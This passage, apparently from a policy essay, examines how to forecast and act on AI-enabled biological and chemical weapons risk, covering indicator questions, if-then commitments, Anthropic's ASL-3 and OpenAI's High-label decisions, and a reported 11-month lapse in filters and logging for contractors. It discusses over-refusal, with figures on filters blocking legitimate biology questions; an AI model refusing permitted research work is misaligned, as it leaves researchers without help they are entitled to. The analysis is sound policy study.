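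| Do officials find uplift? | An American, British or EU government body publishes a finding, from its own tests, that a named AI system gives novices substantially more help with biological or chemical weapons than the internet does. Precautionary labels don't count. | 31 December 2027 | One to two years | Officials may keep a worrying result secret |
| Do chatbots' safeguards fail? | A public body reports that testers posing as ordinary users got biological or chemical weapons help from at least two of the four most widely used chatbots, and that specialists judged the help usable. | 31 December 2027 | Months to two years | Outsiders can't see the answers to judge them |
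| Is DNA screening in force? | The American policy of November 2026 is in full effect, with no postponement or general waiver. Here "no" is the worrying answer. | 31 October 2027 | One to three years | Suppliers may screen badly, and the policy binds only people and organisations with federal money |
| Has AI helped a plotter? | Prosecutors publicly charge someone with making or obtaining a biological or chemical agent to hurt people, and allege that an AI system's instructions helped. | 31 December 2028 | Unknown, perhaps none | Depends on whom the police catch, and the allegation may be false |

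The set is built around a question that only an attack can resolve "yes": "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, will someone other than a government deliberately release a biological or chemical agent that kills at least 1,000 people?" To resolve "yes", the World Health Organization or the government of an affected country must publish a finding by the end of 2033 that the release was probably deliberate. The question doesn't mention AI, so it can resolve without proof of what a chatbot contributed.

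Without the anchor question, forecasters could become very good at predicting trials and indictments without anyone knowing what they think those events imply about the risk of an attack. McCaslin and colleagues posted their extinction question on Metaculus with four indicators and four conditional pairs, in which forecasters estimate the risk of extinction given each answer to an indicator. The same layout here would need the anchor, five indicators and five pairs.

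A forecaster might put the anchor at 2% and give the laboratory question a 10% chance of "yes". If a "yes" would raise her anchor to 5%, then to be consistent she must lower it to about 1.7% after a "no". She might also see a 30% chance that the screening policy won't be in force on time, with a missed deadline raising the anchor only to 2.3%. The laboratory question then has an informativeness of 1.9%, and the screening question 0.1%.

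The screening question still belongs in the set. If the answer is "no", governments would learn that a defence they were counting on isn't there, and they could respond fairly quickly. The question also has a fixed date and a clear answer, so forecasters will get a score within a year.

The indicators overlap, so forecasters shouldn't just multiply their effects. If a trial finds a large effect, officials will probably read it and run their own tests, so a "yes" to the second question would add little. *Conditional Trees* shows how large the error could be. Seven superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction under every combination of answers to four questions. Their average estimate if all four turned out badly was 10.7 times their current one. Multiplying the average effects that the group had earlier given for each question separately yields a factor of about 1,400. That is impossible,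 because their current average was 0.94%, and a risk of 100% would be only 106 times as high. A few extreme answers inflated the separate averages, but much of the gap probably comes from counting the same bad news several times.

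## Deciding in advance what an indicator will trigger

Suppose a laboratory trial finds in 2028 that AI triples novices' success rate. A company that hasn't decided in advance how to respond could spend a year arguing about whether the trial was good enough, while still selling the model. In the worked example, the good trial is worth $13 billion a year only if the decision-maker adopts the safeguard when the result is positive. If she asks for a second trial instead, she gains nothing until its results are in.

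If-then commitments are promises meant to prevent this delay. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company delays the model until they are. In its example, X is the ability to advise someone well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The safeguards must reliably keep a determined user from getting such advice and make terrorists very unlikely to obtain the model itself. A company that can't do both shouldn't release or even store the model.

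The essay argues that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on a promise to add safeguards once a model shows a dangerous capability. Those who think the capability is close expect the promise to bring safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away expect it to require little more than testing. But they also have to agree on what would show the capability, and nobody can run the experiment that would settle it. Companies test models on easier tasks instead. Passing those tasks doesn't clearly show that a model has the capability, so some companies leave a buffer by acting when a model seems close to it.

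A commitment also needs someone to judge the result, a deadline for that judgment, and a way to withdraw the safeguards after a false alarm. Sometimes even the planned response is missing. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework named dangerous capabilities but left the company to choose its response case by case, which makes it easier to choose one that demands little.

### Two decisions in 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than any of its earlier models had (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anthropic's policy required these protections if a model crossed a threshold for help with weapons, or if the company couldn't yet show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company had not determined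 whether Opus 4 needed them.

One piece of evidence was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. In its system card for Opus 4, Anthropic reports an average score of 25% for people with only the internet and 63% for people who also had the model, a ratio of 2.53. The company had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out the danger.

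That was sensible, because the ratio was very imprecise. The internet group scored 25%, plus or minus 13 points, and moving only that score to the ends of its range gives ratios from about 1.7 to 5.3. The upper line was also set too high. With the internet group at 25%, even perfect plans from everyone with AI would have produced a ratio of only 4, so this trial could not have reached the level meant to show significant danger.

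Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 80% threshold for positive evidence, and 0.72 on another, in the range that called for more testing. Outside experts saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company acted early to have the protections ready before a model needed them and to start improving them. The protections included AI filters that read conversations and blocked dangerous answers, rewards for people who found ways round the filters, and more than 100 security controls. Vetted organisations could get exemptions. The company could return to the lower level if it later decided that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

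In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI said it wasn't acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing safeguards. A month later it gave its agent the precautionary High label. An OpenAI employee said that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune (2025).

The test results were modest. OpenAI reports that the agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting and scored below the median PhD scientist at spotting errors in laboratory protocols. It did better at searching the literature, answering four of ten very hard questions where o3 had averaged 1.5. Outside experts thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the agent's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months.

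OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of small gains could carry a model across it without any single step looking important. This is a good argument. Ten successive models, each 10% better than the last, amount to a 2.6-fold improvement, and a company that compares each model only with its predecessor might never act. OpenAI's *GPT-5* applies the same label to the company's next major model, for the same reason.

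Chemical weapons played little part in either decision. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on government institutes. Its filters at first covered only biological weapons. OpenAI used biological tests as indicators for its whole "Biological and Chemical" category.

### What the commitments say now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has one threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The table compares their commitments on known weapons.

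| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, potentially catastrophic weapons | A model can meaningfully help novices to create known biological or chemical threats |
| Who judges | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
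| When | Every three to six months, and on releasing a significantly more capable model | Before release |
| What follows | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | No release until safeguards are sufficient |

At both companies, the people who decide have a stake in selling the model. OpenAI's threshold is also vague. The 2025 wording, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021, but leaves unclear whether the model must help nearly all novices or one in 10,000. The fixed date is useful, though, because if companies compared each new model with rival chatbots, the measured uplift could stay near zero while all the chatbots became more dangerous.

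Anthropic has loosened or reworded its commitments several times. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and run others that weren't designed to show the required safety margin (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy allowed six months and dropped the fixed margin. The reasons were fair, since the short deadline had led to rushed testing and nobody could estimate the margin reliably. Eight days before activating ASL-3, the company also stopped requiring its security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that attackers were more likely to get around the filters than to steal the model.

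Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had previously promised to reduce the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's promise of at least ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons doesn't depend on what competitors do. OpenAI also has a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if rivals release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews.

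Then in May 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for new weapons, from AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that by August the company was saying its models might give such attackers significant uplift but didn't meet the new threshold. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, but the models would probably have met the old threshold, so the rewording makes it a weaker trigger.

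The practical effect may have been small. gentic.news reports that Anthropic adopted protective measures for both thresholds with Mythos 5, though it judged that the model had met only the lower one. But the company avoided having to say whether it met the industry-wide standard for the higher threshold, which calls for security against well-resourced attackers.

More seriously, Anthropic failed to carry out a promise it hadn't changed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological filters didn't run on conversations with contractors who helped to train its models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs. When the company later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse. But for 11 months, the public announcement would have misled anyone forecasting whether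 ASL-3 was fully in force.

### A trigger that waited for certainty

The World Bank's pandemic insurance had much clearer rules than either company. In 2017 the bank sold bonds and similar contracts that could provide up to $425 million to poor countries over three years. Investors lost money if the insurance paid out, so they wanted criteria that nobody could dispute. For a coronavirus, these included:

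- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- at least 250 deaths
- at least 20 deaths in a second country
- a growing number of cases

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, when about 170 people had died. An outside firm confirmed on 17 April that the outbreak met the scheme's criteria. Ten days later, when more than 200,000 people had died, the scheme's managers divided about $196 million among 64 countries, an average of $3 million each.

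The insurance had paid nothing for an earlier Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because too few people died in any other country. A separate cash fund provided about $60 million. Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked at the World Bank, criticised the design in *Nature* in 2019, before COVID-19 appeared.

Investors understandably insisted on proof, since nobody can take back a payout. But every extra condition is another way for a trigger to fail. If the danger is real and each of four independent conditions has an 80% chance of being met in time, the chance that all four are met in time is only 41%. A company that waits for a large trial, a published paper, a government finding and a second trial is also requiring four conditions to be met before it acts.

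### Paying before the flood

Red Cross and Red Crescent societies use forecast-based financing, which releases money before a disaster when a forecast passes an agreed level. They decide in advance what they will do, who will pay and how often they are willing to act "in vain". In 2017 the Bangladesh Red Crescent gave about $60 each to 1,039 poor households shortly before a flood. Researchers later found that these households had eaten better and taken on less high-interest debt than similar households elsewhere.

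The United Nations' emergency fund used a two-stage trigger in Bangladesh in 2020. Agencies would prepare if a ten-day forecast gave more than a 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood, and act if a five-day forecast then predicted that the river would rise well above its danger level. Forecasts met the first condition on 4 July and the second on 11 July, and the fund released $5.2 million before the flood peaked.

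If a scheme acts whenever a reliable forecast gives a chance of 50% or more, up to half of its actions could be unnecessary. That is acceptable under the cost-loss threshold if acting costs less than half of the loss it prevents. A false alarm also wastes less than it seems to, since a poor family that gets $60 keeps the money even if no flood comes.

AI companies have no forecast as reliable as a river forecast, which the Red Cross can check against floods every few years. AI companies can still copy the two stages by preparing safeguards after a weak warning and imposing the burdensome ones after a stronger warning.

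### The dispute over precaution

Supporters of early action emphasize how large the loss could be. NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for classifying its agent as High without definitive evidence. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further, arguing that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. If they are right, a company that waits for a decisive trial will act only after models have gained this ability. The Active Site trial is some evidence against their claim, at least for novices, but it couldn't rule out a doubling of their success rate.

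Critics of early action can point out that companies can withdraw a model from their own servers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone manages a large attack. If so, waiting would be much less dangerous. But this depends on someone watching, and Anthropic went 11 months without logging flagged contractor traffic. Researchers also took years to explain Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax attack. And the argument doesn't apply to models that people have downloaded.

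Precaution also hinders research. OpenAI trains its public models to give general explanations in areas such as virology, immunology and genetic engineering, but to withhold practical detail. Vaccine researchers need help in these areas. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters sometimes block legitimate questions. Dangerous questions are so rare that even an accurate filter would mostly block harmless ones. If users ask ten million legitimate biology questions and 100 dangerous ones each week, a filter that blocks 1% of the legitimate questions and 95% of the dangerous ones will block 100,000 legitimate questions and 95 dangerous ones.

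The other objection is that repeated precaution makes warnings meaningless. If a company labels every new model High because it can't prove otherwise, readers learn nothing from the label and may ignore it when a trial does find large uplift. This objection is strong against a label used both to trigger safeguards and to warn the public. A company could separate these uses by publishing one level for "we can't rule this out" and another for "we found this". gentic.news suggests intermediate warning levels for a related reason, that difficult measurements bias companies towards deciding that a model hasn't crossed a threshold.

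Under an AI policy proposal discussed in Transformer, governments would list possible findings, including actual harms, and decide in advance how to respond to each. This wouldn't end the dispute, but the argument would take place before anyone had a product launch to protect.

### Measures that need little proof

How much evidence a decision-maker needs depends on the measure. If each wrongly blocked question in the filter example costs a user $5 of time, the yearly cost to users is $26 million. Suppose computing, staff and delayed research raise the total to $1 billion a year, and the filters remove only 2% of the expected loss because attackers can use other models. If an epidemic would cause a $20 trillion loss, the filters break even at an annual risk of 0.25%. Both of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% before hearing any bad news,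 so on these numbers the filters are worth having without another trial. The $100 billion safeguard needed a risk of 0.71% to break even.

These are rough judgements about other measures.

| Measure | Cost of a false alarm | How easily it can be undone | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing filters and testing them | Staff time | At once | A rising exam score |
| Filters with exemptions for vetted researchers | Blocked questions and extra computing | In days | Tests that can't rule out danger |
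| Postponing a downloadable release | Delayed research and less competition | By releasing the model later | Tests that can't rule out danger |
| Compulsory DNA screening | Costs and delays on orders | Slowly, by changing the law | Moderate, since it also stops attackers without AI |
| Ending AI help for most biology | Lost medical research | In days, but the lost work is gone | A large effect in a good laboratory trial |

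Postponing a downloadable release is the clearest case for precaution, because the company can still release the model next year but can never take it back once it is out. Even so, a postponement that nobody reviews can become permanent, and the benefits lost by withholding the model then grow every year.

### Ending a false alarm

Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections, but set no date or test for doing so. The Active Site trial, whose volunteers could use Opus 4, found no clear benefit when it reported nine months later. By then Anthropic had newer models, and its current policy promises to maintain or improve the protections. It may well be right to keep them, but whether Opus 4 had needed them stopped mattering before anyone could answer the question. The same will probably happen with most AI alarms, so companies that wait for proof that a model was safe before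 removing a safeguard will rarely remove one.

An expiry date works better for costly measures. Here is how a company could use the laboratory question from the draft cluster, which resolves "yes" only if a trial finds at least a threefold effect:

- **Early warning:** If new models correct most of the mistakes that held back volunteers in the last trial, the company prepares tighter limits on laboratory advice within 60 days.
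- **Trigger:** If the question resolves "yes", it imposes those limits within 30 days, with exemptions for vetted researchers.
- **Judges:** Three outside scientists, appointed before the trial starts and paid whatever they decide, rule on disputed results within two weeks.
- **Withdrawal:** The limits expire after a year unless the judges renew them. They end sooner if an equally large trial of current models puts the upper limit of AI's effect below a doubling.

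The Active Site trial would not have met that last condition, because its interval for the core tasks ran up to 2.62. Cheap filters should have the opposite default and stay on unless the judges vote to remove them. If the judges miss a meeting, the company wrongly blocks some questions for a few more months but doesn't drop a safeguard by accident.
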